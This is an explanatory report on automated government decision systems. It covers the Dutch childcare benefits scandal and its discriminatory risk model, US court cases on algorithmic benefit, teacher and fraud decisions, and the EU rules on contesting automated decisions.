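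The government has continued to propose new uses of automation. Santow and Sacher (2026) criticised a bill that would allow automated decisions in the National Disability Insurance Scheme with few safeguards. They want the law to specify which decisions are safe to automate and to require effective oversight and review. Parliament can make such a system lawful by expressly authorising it, but disabled people would still need a way to find and correct its mistakes.

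## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority spent years reclaiming childcare benefit from parents who had made small mistakes or none, and it treated many of them as fraudsters. By a common estimate, it wrongly accused about 26,000 parents between 2005 and 2019. The debts were so large mainly because officials applied a strict reading of the law by hand, although people often cite the case as a scandal about an algorithm. The authority did also use a learned risk model that discriminated by nationality.

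The benefit covers part of the cost of formal childcare for about 583,000 households, according to *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a July 2020 report by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens). The tax authority's benefits office, Toeslagen, paid advances before checking claims and settled the amounts later, so a mistake could easily leave a household in debt.

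### Four causes of harm

| Cause | How it worked | Harm it best explains |
|---|---|---|
| Strict reading of the law | Officials reclaimed all the benefit for a long period over a small shortfall or a missing document | The size of the debts |
| Risk model, 2013–2019 | Software picked applications for manual checks | Late payments, and part of who faced checks |
| Group investigations, from 2013 | Officials acted against the clients of a suspect childcare agency together | Honest families losing benefits because of their agency |
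| Blacklist, until February 2020 | Tax staff recorded signs of possible fraud | A lasting record of suspicion |

Parents had to pay part of the childcare bill. Until the end of 2019, staff could stop and reclaim the benefit if information was missing or a parent had left a small part of this contribution unpaid, according to a letter to parliament from the finance ministry (Ministerie van Financiën, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën*, 2022). For example, a parent with a €12,000 annual childcare bill and an 80% benefit would receive €9,600 and owe the remaining €2,400. If the parent paid only €2,200, a proportionate rule would cover 80% of the €11,800 actually paid and reclaim €160. Under the all-or-nothing approach, staff could reclaim the full €9,600.

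The benefits office could refuse a personal payment plan to parents it labelled as having acted with "intent or gross negligence". In some periods it applied the label automatically to any debt above a certain amount, according to its own study, *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024). An unpaid €200 could lead to a €9,600 debt, which could then lead to the label.

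A team called CAF ran the group investigations, looking for organisers of benefit fraud and mostly targeting childcare agencies. A tip might concern childminders' hours that did not add up, or several parents' accounts being used from one internet address, which would also happen if an agency helped parents with their forms. Officials followed what they called the 80/20 approach, accepting the risk of acting against honest parents.

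The blacklist, known as FSV, broke privacy law in several ways, and the tax authority switched it off on 27 February 2020. In the benefits office's study of 2,400 checked applications, the office had added the applicant to FSV within a year in only 62 cases. The list therefore explains little of what happened to these applicants, though the study could not measure harm outside the benefits office.

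### How the risk model worked

Staff at the benefits office built the model in 2013 from applications that officials had already found correct or incorrect. Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021) reports that the model ran each month before the office paid childcare and rent benefits, until November 2019. It compared each new or changed application with the earlier ones on several dozen indicators. For childcare benefits, these included income, the number of children, whether the parent had a partner, existing benefit debts and the distance between home and childcare.

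Each answer added or subtracted points on a scorecard, and the total became a risk score between 0 and 1. The average score was 0.05, and more than 90% of applications scored below 0.2. The office sent its staff as many of the highest-scoring applications as they had time to check.

The results of those checks became new training examples. The model therefore learned mainly from people it had already selected, a problem known as selective labels. The office also added some randomly chosen applications, which should have reduced the problem, but the ministry's letter does not give their number. If benefit debts raised the score, a demand for repayment would also have made another check more likely.

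One indicator recorded whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The office included it partly because a gang had recently committed fraud by claiming benefits in the names of Bulgarians, and partly because staff thought foreign applicants made more mistakes. Not being a citizen raised the score, but never enough on its own to trigger a check. Dutch citizens with a second nationality counted as Dutch.

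The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens ruled that the model's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. A foreign applicant's right to the benefit depended on lawful residence, and the model had no indicator for that. The government's internal auditors also found that the model had used nationality until October 2018, when the office dropped the indicator for childcare because it no longer helped to predict errors. The indicator remained in use for rent benefit until April 2019.

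Removing the nationality indicator would not have been enough, because the model also used how long ago a person had received a citizen number, which was linked to nationality. According to the office's own documents, this second indicator was meant to show how long someone had been in the Netherlands. The Ministry of Finance drew attention to this only in 2022, when it compared about 79,000 people checked between 2014 and 2019 with everyone receiving the benefits. Single people, people on low incomes and people without Dutch nationality were over-represented among those checked.

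Some of that difference might have arisen without bias, since people on low incomes receive the largest benefits and their mistakes can cost more. But for years the office had reviewed the model's technical performance and financial yield without properly examining whom it selected.

### What the reviewing official could have caught

The official who received a selected application saw neither the score nor the reason for the selection. They checked the application against the legal requirements and asked the parent for documents if something seemed wrong. This check could catch an ordinary false positive, such as a correct application from a parent whose childcare was far from home. Officials left the benefit unchanged or raised it in between 30% and 40% of the selected applications.

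Hiding the score had the advantage that officials couldn't defer to it. But they still knew that the application had been selected for a check, and without knowing why, they couldn't resolve the specific doubt. If the model had flagged an application mainly because of the distance between home and childcare, a phone call might have established that the parent worked next door to the nursery. An official who didn't know the reason had to check everything, which meant more documents that a parent could fail to supply or the office could lose. The Ministerie van Financiën accepts that lost or badly recorded documents led to wrongful corrections.

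The official also could not tell from a single file that the model was discriminating. The screen showed nationality, but to notice a pattern the official would have needed the same information about people the model had not selected. An analyst with access to data on both groups could have found the pattern in 2014.

A reduced benefit also did not prove that the model was right. The benefits office's study includes 100 childcare cases in which the model selected the application and staff then stopped the benefit. Staff had asked for information in 92 of them and received no complete answer in 88. They sent a reminder in only six of those 88, although the law required one before they could stop a benefit. If the office recorded such cases as incorrect applications, it trained the model on the same mistake the IRS made, which was to count a failure to reply as an error.

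### How the scandal came out

Childcare businesses noticed the pattern before any official body did. Nextens, a Dutch tax publisher, reports that a childminding agency in Eindhoven discovered in 2016 that the tax authority kept parents' second nationality in a spreadsheet. A nursery in Almere complained after half its parents lost their benefit. Nearly all of those who lost it were of foreign origin. The lawyer Eva González Pérez took up the Eindhoven parents' cases, and members of parliament including Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten kept questioning ministers. The newspaper Trouw and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws investigated together.

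The National Ombudsman criticised the tax authority in August 2017 for its treatment of several hundred families. Officials regarded this as an isolated case that they had already resolved. In March 2020, reports by an advisory committee and the government's auditors established that the problems were much more widespread.

The data protection authority had received its first tip in April 2017. In July the tax authority told the regulator in writing that it held no data on Dutch applicants' second nationality and did not use nationality to select people for checks. Both statements were false. Inspectors who visited in April 2019 could see second nationalities on the benefits office's screens. In January 2020 the system still held them for 110,000 Dutch citizens, of whom 3,400 had applied for childcare benefit.

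The regulator also found that CAF had used nationality in its group investigations. In two cases, officials had requested a list of all applicants with a particular nationality. CAF had planned monthly counts of applications by nationality from July 2013, but the regulator couldn't establish how often they took place. An employee had deleted the queries and their results, citing privacy rules. One result survived only because there was another copy in a staff member's own files.

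Parliament had similar trouble getting accurate answers about the model. In December 2021 the finance ministry said that CAF investigations within the benefits office had not used the model. After journalists asked questions, the ministry looked again and admitted in April 2022 that staff had passed the risk scores to people working on those investigations.

### Why the courts upheld the reclaims

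Parents who went to court usually lost until October 2019, when the Council of State, the highest court for such cases, ruled against the all-or-nothing approach. *Ongekend onrecht* (Parlementaire ondervragingscommissie Kinderopvangtoeslag, 2020), the report of the first parliamentary inquiry, found that the law had never required such a harsh reading. Judges had reasoned away general principles, such as proportionality, that should have protected parents.

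The law made judges' work harder because it contained no hardship clause. The inquiry also found that ministries did not always try to compile complete files for court cases, so judges may have decided some on partial evidence. Brenninkmeijer (2021), in *‘De grondbeginselen van de rechtsstaat zijn geschonden’ als ‘verschrikkelijk ongeluk’*, blames a lack of distance between lawmakers, administrators and judges.

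The rulings then became a reason not to change the practice, because officials could point out that it had held up in court. The courts, however, had largely accepted the officials' reading of the law. Unlike many Robodebt claimants, Dutch parents often did not win even their individual cases.

The model's nearly 93,000 selections led to only about 3,700 formal objections and 334 appeals. In the study's sample of childcare cases selected by the model, the office accepted 46 of 67 objections or requests for revision.

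### Two inquiries, a resignation and the fines

The 2020 inquiry concluded that lawmakers, the tax authority and the courts had all violated basic principles of the rule of law. It did not examine the blacklist or the risk profiles, which were outside its remit. Prime Minister Mark Rutte's cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021, about four weeks after the report.

A second inquiry, reported in Tweede Kamer's *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), examined thirty years of fraud policy and concluded that the state had stopped distinguishing between fraud and mistakes. It also criticised how the government financed enforcement. Departments justified anti-fraud work by the money it would recover, which gave them a reason to look for more fraud even where there was none. The inquiry found that the patterns behind the scandal still existed and that it could happen again "tomorrow".

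This inquiry did cover the model and found that the benefits office had not corrected for bias, had used statistically irrelevant indicators and had confused the risk of an error with the risk of fraud.

The data protection authority fined the finance minister, who is legally responsible for the tax authority, €2.75 million in December 2021 for the use of nationality and €3.7 million in April 2022 for the blacklist. Both fines came after the tax authority had stopped using the systems, and were in effect payments from the state to itself.

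### How much blame belongs to the model

Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) puts the model close to the centre of the scandal, saying that racial profiling was built into the system's design and led to tens of thousands of false accusations. Amnesty's question-and-answer sheet, *Veelgestelde vragen over het rapport Xenofobe Machines* (2021), is more cautious and calls the model a small but important part of the scandal.

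Most victims probably came to the benefits office's attention in some way other than through the model. The model selected just over 80,000 people, and by January 2024 the compensation scheme had recognised about 5,500 of them as victims. The scheme has recognised well over 20,000 parents in all. The model also screened only advance payments, whereas the office made many of its reclaims when it settled a claim after the end of the year.

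The benefits office's study compared childcare applicants selected by the model with others whom staff had checked because they received a large benefit. Apart from applicants sampled because they were recognised victims, 146 of 500 in the first group had gained recognition and 145 of 500 in the second. Within the first group, the share was 29% both among people whose benefit staff had cut or stopped and among those whose benefit had stayed the same or risen. Whatever made these people victims, it was usually not the check that followed the model's selection. (The scheme may also have recognised people too readily, which would blur the comparison.)

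The study concludes that officials did not treat people selected by the model more harshly than others. Two outside professors validated its design and results, but the office was investigating itself, and the comparison group was not fully independent because it was selected using some of the model's data preparation. A larger limitation is that the study did not examine whether the model had selected the right people. If every check is harsh, choosing someone for a check because of their nationality harms them even if the official then treats them like everyone else.

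The model contributed to the discrimination, but the office's reading of the law caused most of the financial ruin. Without the model, the office would have chosen families by other means, and those families would have faced equally large debts under the same reading. If the office had kept the model but read the law proportionately, foreign parents would still have faced more checks and sometimes waited months for their money, but the €200 shortfall would have cost them €160. The law did not require the office's reading, so much of the blame belongs to the managers and ministers who kept it and the judges who approved it.

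### Compensation in 2026

The government promised in January 2021 to pay affected parents a fixed sum quickly, and recognised victims have received at least €30,000. Nearly all full individual assessments are now complete, according to 1848.nl's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen over de periode januari t/m juni 2026 (23e VGR)* (2026), and the work has moved on to parents with larger losses.

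That stage is slow. Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026) reports that one foundation handles about 300 of these claims a month but needs to handle at least 675 to meet the government's end-of-2027 target. At the current rate, the work would last into 2029. Enneking's *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken* (2026) reports that the government has also sent parliament a bill to clarify the steps and deadlines.

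The compensation scheme has also made mistakes in parents' favour. In June the newspaper NRC reported that the finance ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims, which would mean at least €600 million in undue payments. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) summarises the findings, which are based on internal documents and accounts from seven people involved in the assessments. Senior officials and politicians ignored warnings, and the extra cases delayed help for the real victims. The ministry is not asking for the money back, which would have been hard to do after a scandal about reclaims. But more careful assessments at the start would have helped the families who had lost most.

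Some families lost their children to foster care. The government had promised to review all of these cases, but EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) reports that it is not doing so for now. In a ruling published on 25 November, a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to the children of an affected parent. Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026) put parliamentary questions about the ruling to the government in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*.

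### What changed in Dutch algorithm policy

In late 2021 several public bodies were trying out algorithm registers, public lists of the algorithms they use, and a national register opened in December 2022. The national register was still far from complete when the Court of Audit surveyed government organisations in 2024. A full entry for the benefits model would have shown that citizenship was one of its indicators, and parents' lawyers could have challenged this years earlier. The entry would not have shown the all-or-nothing approach, because that was not part of the algorithm.

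The benefits office has also changed what its reviewers see. In 2021 it tested a replacement system on 500 rent-benefit applications. The system picked applications using fixed signs of confusion, such as a rent that changed three times quickly. The official knew why the system had picked an application and told the applicant. By December 2024 the office was running a second pilot of another rent-benefit model and had not finished assessing the model's effects on human rights.

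Similar discrimination came to light at DUO, the student-finance agency. DUO checked whether students who received the higher grant for living away from home really did so, and chose whom to check partly by type of education, age and distance from their parents' address. These criteria did not include origin, but DUO disproportionately checked students with a migration background. In 2024 the government apologised for indirect discrimination.

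In May 2026 a commission called for a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because it risks discrimination, according to NL Times' *recipients of childcare benefits with dual nationality* (2026). The benefits office had argued in its 2024 study that it still needs some form of risk selection because it receives too many applications to check them all by hand.

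## Contesting a decision: rights and court rulings

Dutch parents had a right to object, but neither they nor the official handling their file knew why the model had selected it. Contestation is a challenge by the affected person to a decision or to the tool behind it. It corrects mistakes only if that person has five things.

| What the person needs | What happens without it | Where it was missing |
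|---|---|---|
| Notice that a tool played a part | They dispute the official's conclusion and leave the score or link behind it alone | The Dutch SyRI system |
| Reasons specific to the case | They have to guess what to disprove | Idaho's care budgets |
| The data and the calculation | They can say the result is wrong but can't show where | Houston's teacher scores |
| A reviewer free to differ | The reviewer applies the same rule again | Idaho's hearing officers |
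| Relief while waiting | They lose money or care before they win | Michigan's fraud system |

US courts have dealt mainly with the last four. European law also gives people some right to know that software was involved.

### What due process protects

The US Constitution forbids government from taking someone's property without due process of law. Courts interpret property to include benefits that a person already receives and public jobs that the employer can end only for good cause. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court required states to hold a hearing before stopping a person's welfare payments.

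In other cases, judges apply *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) and weigh three things: what the person stands to lose, the risk of a wrongful loss and how far extra safeguards would reduce it, and the cost to the government. The second factor makes a tool's error rate legally relevant. A tool that is wrong in 15% of cases needs a better appeal process than one that is wrong in 1%.

Job applicants are in a weaker position because they usually have no property interest in a job they do not yet hold. The OPM hiring memo also states that it creates no enforceable right. If a résumé tool wrongly screened out an applicant, the applicant could not enforce the memo's safeguards but could still rely on other law, such as the ban on discrimination.

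### Idaho's care budgets

Idaho funds home care for adults with developmental disabilities who could otherwise live in an institution. An assessor records each person's needs, and software uses that record to calculate a yearly budget. For one woman, the software started at $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 because of her age, added $8,881.87 for her living situation, and then made further adjustments.

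In 2011 Idaho sent notices of budget cuts without explaining them. According to the ACLU of Idaho, which represented the people affected, the state at first called its reasons trade secrets. A federal appeals court upheld an order blocking the cuts in 2015. The court said reasons must be detailed enough for a person to "prepare a responsive defense", Courthouse News reported.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) then examined the tool itself. The state had started with 3,512 records but built the formula from only 733, about a fifth, because the rest contained errors or gaps. (The court puts the loss at 66%, which matches these figures only if the 1,300 records the state discarded first are excluded.) State officials had never counted how many people the tool gave too little, but they estimated 10% to 15%, or roughly 360 to 540 of the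 3,600 participants. They had planned to test the tool regularly but stopped on legal advice once the lawsuit began.

People could once ask an official to reconsider their budget, and 62% of those reviews led to an increase. The reviews were correcting many budgets when the state abolished them. The 62% is not the tool's error rate, though, because people with inadequate budgets were the most likely to ask for a review.

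The appeal that remained was much weaker. A manager could raise a budget only for "health and safety", a term nobody had defined, and did not have to give reasons for refusing. A hearing officer could send the case back but could not change the amount. The state also barred people from using the assessor's scoring booklet at hearings, because a publisher held the copyright. Assessors copied scores from the booklet by hand, and a difference of a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars.

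The court held that the tool's unreliability itself violated due process, as did several features of the appeal. It required the state to:

- write down what "health and safety" means and what evidence would prove it;
- give reasons when it refuses an increase;
- find a competent person who commits to helping with the appeal before it confirms a cut;
- let participants use the relevant scoring pages, under a confidentiality order if necessary;
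- improve the tool and test it regularly, under a plan drawn up with the participants' lawyers.

The duty to test goes further than most of these rulings because it also helps people who never appeal. But the court left the details to negotiation, and the ACLU of Idaho says the state has still not introduced a fair replacement. In 2024 the court appointed a special master, an outside expert who supervises compliance, to speed up the process. The dispute over secrecy also returned when Idaho considered another assessment tool whose publisher did not let Medicaid recipients see the manual. According to the ACLU of Idaho, a judge ruled that withholding the manual throughout an appeal "defies logic".

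### Arkansas's home-care formula

In 2016 Arkansas replaced nurses' judgement with a formula that set the hours of home care for about 8,000 disabled people, according to the Associated Press (2018). Seven of them sued in January 2017, claiming that the change had cut their hours by 43% on average (*Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, 2017, Justia). The state's Supreme Court upheld a temporary order protecting them while the case continued.

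The Arkansas claimants won in May 2018, but on a narrower ground than those in Idaho. According to the Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information*, the judge ruled that the state had not properly told the public about the formula when it adopted the rule. He did not decide whether the formula measured need correctly, so the state could fix the problem by adopting the same formula again with better notice.

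The department tried to do so within days, through an emergency rule. The judge blocked that too, because recipients would have lost hours before they could comment, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Judge* (2018). He later held the department in contempt. In 2019 the state's Supreme Court overturned that finding by five votes to two because the emergency rule had complied with his original order, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reports.

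According to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, a federal Medicaid official had told the state that it could not simply let nurses use their discretion. Individual nurses may also treat people with the same needs differently, which a formula can avoid.

After the first lawsuit got rid of its formula, Arkansas moved to a different system. *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account from the claimants' side, says that the new system found 30% of the people on the programme ineligible for any care, and that many lost their care before they could appeal. Three of them sued to establish that people keep their care during an appeal. Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case* (2023) reports that the state settled in 2023 for that amount and agreed to change its procedures.

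### Houston's secret teacher scores

From 2011, the Houston school district used software from SAS, a private company, to rate many teachers. The software compared the growth in the test scores of a teacher's pupils with the state average, then divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of uncertainty. If the pupils fell 4.1 points short and the standard error was 2, the teacher scored −2.05 and received the lowest of five ratings. With the same standard error, a shortfall of 3.9 points gave a score of −1.95 and the next rating up.

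The district wanted to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. It did not check the scores, and SAS would not reveal its program to the district or the teachers. An expert for the teachers could not reproduce the scores, even with far more access than a teacher would have. The district also told teachers that it would not promptly correct a mistake, because that would require paying for a new analysis of the whole district, which could change everyone else's score.

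In the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017), the judge relied on an older case about air traffic controllers. Their employer had dismissed them over drug tests, and they could not have the samples retested because the samples no longer existed. Teachers who could not check their scores were in the same position. The judge wrote that the proper remedy for such a policy is to "overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact", and he did not order SAS to open its program.

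That makes the agency that chose the tool bear the consequences of secrecy, which is sensible, because only the agency can negotiate access. But the ruling protects only teachers' ability to check that their scores were calculated from the right data using the vendor's method. The judge rejected the teachers' claim that the scores measured teaching too poorly to be a rational basis for decisions, because the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools".

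The judge had only allowed the surviving claim to go to trial. The district settled before trial and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they cannot independently test or challenge, according to the American Federation of Teachers. Houston's teachers got what they had asked for, but no higher court ruled on the principle.

### Michigan's automated fraud findings

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency let software called the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) decide that people had committed fraud. MiDAS flagged a claim and sent a multiple-choice questionnaire. Certain answers, or a failure to reply, led to a finding of fraud. Many of the people were no longer claiming benefits when the agency wrote to them. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* reports that a fault in importing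 data often caused the system to accuse people based on incomplete information.

The 93% in that headline is one of several published error rates, which cover different groups of cases.

| Review | Fraud findings reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| First state review, 2016 | 22,427 | 93% |
| Full review, 2017: computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Full review, 2017: investigator involved | 22,589 | 44% |
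| Full review, 2017: both groups | 62,784 | 70% |

The first row comes from Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) and the others from the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). The full review covered only people who had never appealed. Investigators' findings were wrong less often than the computer's, but still in 44% of cases. The software may have referred stronger or weaker cases to investigators, which would affect the comparison.

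A reversal did not always mean that the agency owed the person money. The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended fraud. In others, an employer had reported wages for a whole quarter, but the person had not earned them in the weeks they claimed for. Robodebt's income averaging made much the same mistake. MiDAS was therefore far worse at identifying fraud than at identifying overpayments, and the penalties resulted from the fraud findings.

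In December 2014 the agency demanded $19,910 from Grant Bauserman, and he appealed on time through its website. The agency took his tax refund in June 2015 anyway. In September it accepted that he had been eligible, declared its decisions void and returned the money.

### Who paid for MiDAS

In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), four of the seven Michigan Supreme Court justices ruled that people like Bauserman could sue the state for damages, which the agency had disputed. People can seek money from the state for a violation of their rights under Michigan's constitution unless the constitution leaves enforcement to another branch of government or that branch has provided an adequate remedy. A refund after a successful appeal was not adequate, because the plaintiffs claimed that the state had taken their money without a fair process.

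Two dissenting justices replied that only the legislature may create a right to damages. Their objection has some merit, since taxpayers pay the damages and the legislature sets the budget. But if a state only has to return what it took, it has little financial reason to check beforehand.

The state settled for $20 million. An earlier ruling on deadlines had limited the case to people who first lost money on or after 9 March 2015, which reduced the group from the agency's first estimate of roughly 40,000 to 8,205, according to MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024). Of those 8,205 people, 3,206 filed claims. Each received more than the state had seized from them, and 969 received further awards, averaging $4,131, for hardships such as eviction or bankruptcy.

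A separate federal lawsuit against individual officials and the contractors achieved much less. In 2023, the appeals court gave two supervisors immunity (*Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, published by FindLaw). Officials are liable for damages only if they violate a clearly established right, and no earlier case had dealt with notices like these, sent months or years before the state collected any money. The court did not decide whether the notices were lawful. The trial court had also refused to let the plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone affected, so only four plaintiffs remained.

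In January 2022 the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan found that the role of one contractor, FAST, in developing the deficient forms was still in dispute. A trial might have shown when a vendor is liable for an agency's process. The four plaintiffs instead settled for $180,000, and FAST and the other contractor, CSG, maintained that they would have won, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *4 Michiganders falsely accused of unemployment fraud settle for $180K*.

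### When a score counts as a decision in Europe

The protections in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) do not depend on whether a person has property to lose. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. Under Article 15, people can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such a decision.

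The word "solely" seems to exclude any tool that only advises an official. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed that exclusion in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a low SCHUFA score. SCHUFA disclosed the score but would not say how it weighed the data, and argued that the bank had made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision, because the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, SCHUFA would not have had to explain its formula, and the bank could not have explained it because it had never seen it.

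OMB's principal-basis test deals with the same problem, but OPM interprets it for hiring as a question of whether an official reviewed the record and can justify the result from it. In SCHUFA, the court instead considered how far the outcome depends on the score in practice, and it was told that a low score led the bank to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

If officials read every file, give reasons from the record and follow the tool in 99% of cases, the tool may fall outside OPM's high-impact category. The 99% rate is evidence of strong reliance under the SCHUFA approach, though officials may also rarely override a tool because it is accurate. A high-impact label places duties on the agency, while Article 22 gives the person a right to enforce.

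The SCHUFA case concerned a private contract and a score from an outside company. Its reasoning fits a benefit agency that buys risk scores from a vendor, but it fits less well when one agency both calculates the score and makes the decision, because the person then knows whom to ask. National courts will have to decide how strongly an official must rely on a score before Article 22 applies.

### Explanations and trade secrets

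In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled on a case in which a mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used, in a form an ordinary person can follow. Handing over a complex formula would not meet this requirement, but explaining how far different personal data would have changed the result could.

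For a benefit claimant, such an explanation might be that her score would have fallen below the cut-off without the property record. She would then know which record to dispute, but not whether the formula was sensible or whether it treated a whole group unfairly.

National law cannot simply exclude trade secrets from the right to an explanation. A company that claims a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the two sides' interests. This procedure is more flexible than the Houston remedy, under which the agency had to disclose the calculation or stop using the scores for dismissals. But it requires a regulator or judge with the time and skill to read the material.

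In February 2020 the district court in The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI, a Dutch government system, violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights. SyRI linked records on benefits, taxes, work, debts and other matters, and reported people who seemed at risk of committing fraud. The state did not publish the risk indicators or the model, so neither the people affected nor the court could check how the system worked or whether it discriminated. The state also did not automatically tell people that it had reported them.

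The court left open whether a SyRI report was an automated decision under Article 22, so the ruling did not depend on whether a decision was based "solely" on automated processing. Civil-rights groups and a trade union had challenged the system as a whole, so no one had to prove that a particular report was wrong, and the ruling ended the system's legal basis for everyone. The government did not appeal.

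### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act puts duties on the makers and users of high-risk systems. These include AI that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits or to reduce or reclaim them, and AI that screens job applicants. A listed system can be exempt from the high-risk category if it does not materially influence decisions, for example because it only does preparatory work. But this exception never applies to a system that profiles people, so an agency couldn't exempt a personal risk score by showing that officials review it carefully.

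| Duty | Who owes it | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | Maker and user | People who can interpret, override and stop the system, and who know about automation bias; the user must give them training and authority |
| Impact assessment | Public bodies and some private users | Before first use, a description of who could suffer harm, how oversight will work and how people can complain |
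| Notice | User | Telling people that the system makes or helps make decisions about them |
| Explanation | User | On request, the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements |

The right to an explanation covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22, it applies even if the decision was not solely automated, so a claimant would not have to prove how strongly the official relied on the tool.

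The duties for the listed high-risk uses were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but amendments adopted that year moved them to 2 December 2027. The postponement does not expressly cover the right to an explanation, but people may struggle to use that right before December 2027 because it depends on a system being high-risk, and the rules for classifying systems are also postponed. For systems that public authorities already use, the deadline is 2 August 2030 unless the design changes significantly before then.

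The Act's definition of AI, like OMB's, leaves out fixed-rule systems. Its preamble also says that tools for tax authorities' administrative proceedings should not count as high-risk law enforcement systems, so software that selects tax audits may be exempt from most of these duties. The GDPR applies regardless of the technology, so its Article 22 would cover a fixed-rule system that decided a benefit on its own.

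### Who appeals, and what a win changes

Few people appeal, even when the tool is usually wrong. In Michigan, people appealed about 7% of the fraud cases from the MiDAS period. Appeals resolved 4,955 cases, while 62,784 went unchallenged. The full review reversed about 44,000 of the unchallenged findings. Even if every appeal had succeeded, appeals would have corrected only about one in ten wrong findings. Appeal rates were even lower in the Robodebt scheme and among people selected by the Dutch benefits model.

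People may fail to contest a decision because they receive poor notice or can't manage an appeal alone. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that Michigan's auditor found inadequate notices had kept people from appealing in time. In Idaho, 859 participants had neither a guardian nor a close relative living with them. A care coordinator testified that none of her clients could manage an appeal without help, and that hearings alone usually took two to four hours. When asked how the state made sure someone filed appeals for people without support, a manager replied, "I'm not aware that we do anything."

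Appeals are also subject to the selective labels problem because they test only the decisions people contest, so an agency can't infer its overall error rate from them. Open Minds reports that only 8% of appealed MiDAS fraud findings were upheld, compared with about 30% of unchallenged findings in the later review, probably because people with strong cases were more likely to appeal. But an agency that assumes people agree with every decision they don't appeal will underestimate its error rate, counting thousands of wrong findings as correct.

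Class actions have brought about more change than individual appeals, but they are slow and expensive. The Idaho court awarded the participants' lawyers $400,234 in fees for four years' work, and the case was not over. It would not make sense for a single claimant to spend that much disputing a care budget, let alone a tax refund.

Agencies have also repeated old mistakes in new systems. WKAR's *Michigan settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud cases* (2017) reported that the state had settled a lawsuit by a trade union and others with an agreement that codified the end of automatic fraud findings by its Unemployment Insurance Agency. During the pandemic, workers alleged that the same agency had ordered them to repay benefits before it had decided their appeals. The agency's *Michiganders benefit from UIA reforms inspired by pandemic-era lawsuit* (2025) announced the final settlement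 of that case and credited it with clearer letters and better guidance for claimants.

When an appeal succeeds, the agency could identify what caused the mistake and search for other cases with the same cause. If one claimant shows that the software matched her to a stranger's flat by name and birth year, the agency can list everyone the software flagged on such a match and check their cases without waiting for them to complain. Michigan had the records to do something similar all along. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that Sander Levin, a member of Congress, called for a review of all the automated findings after the state had checked only some of them. The agency finished that review two years after it had switched off the automatic findings.
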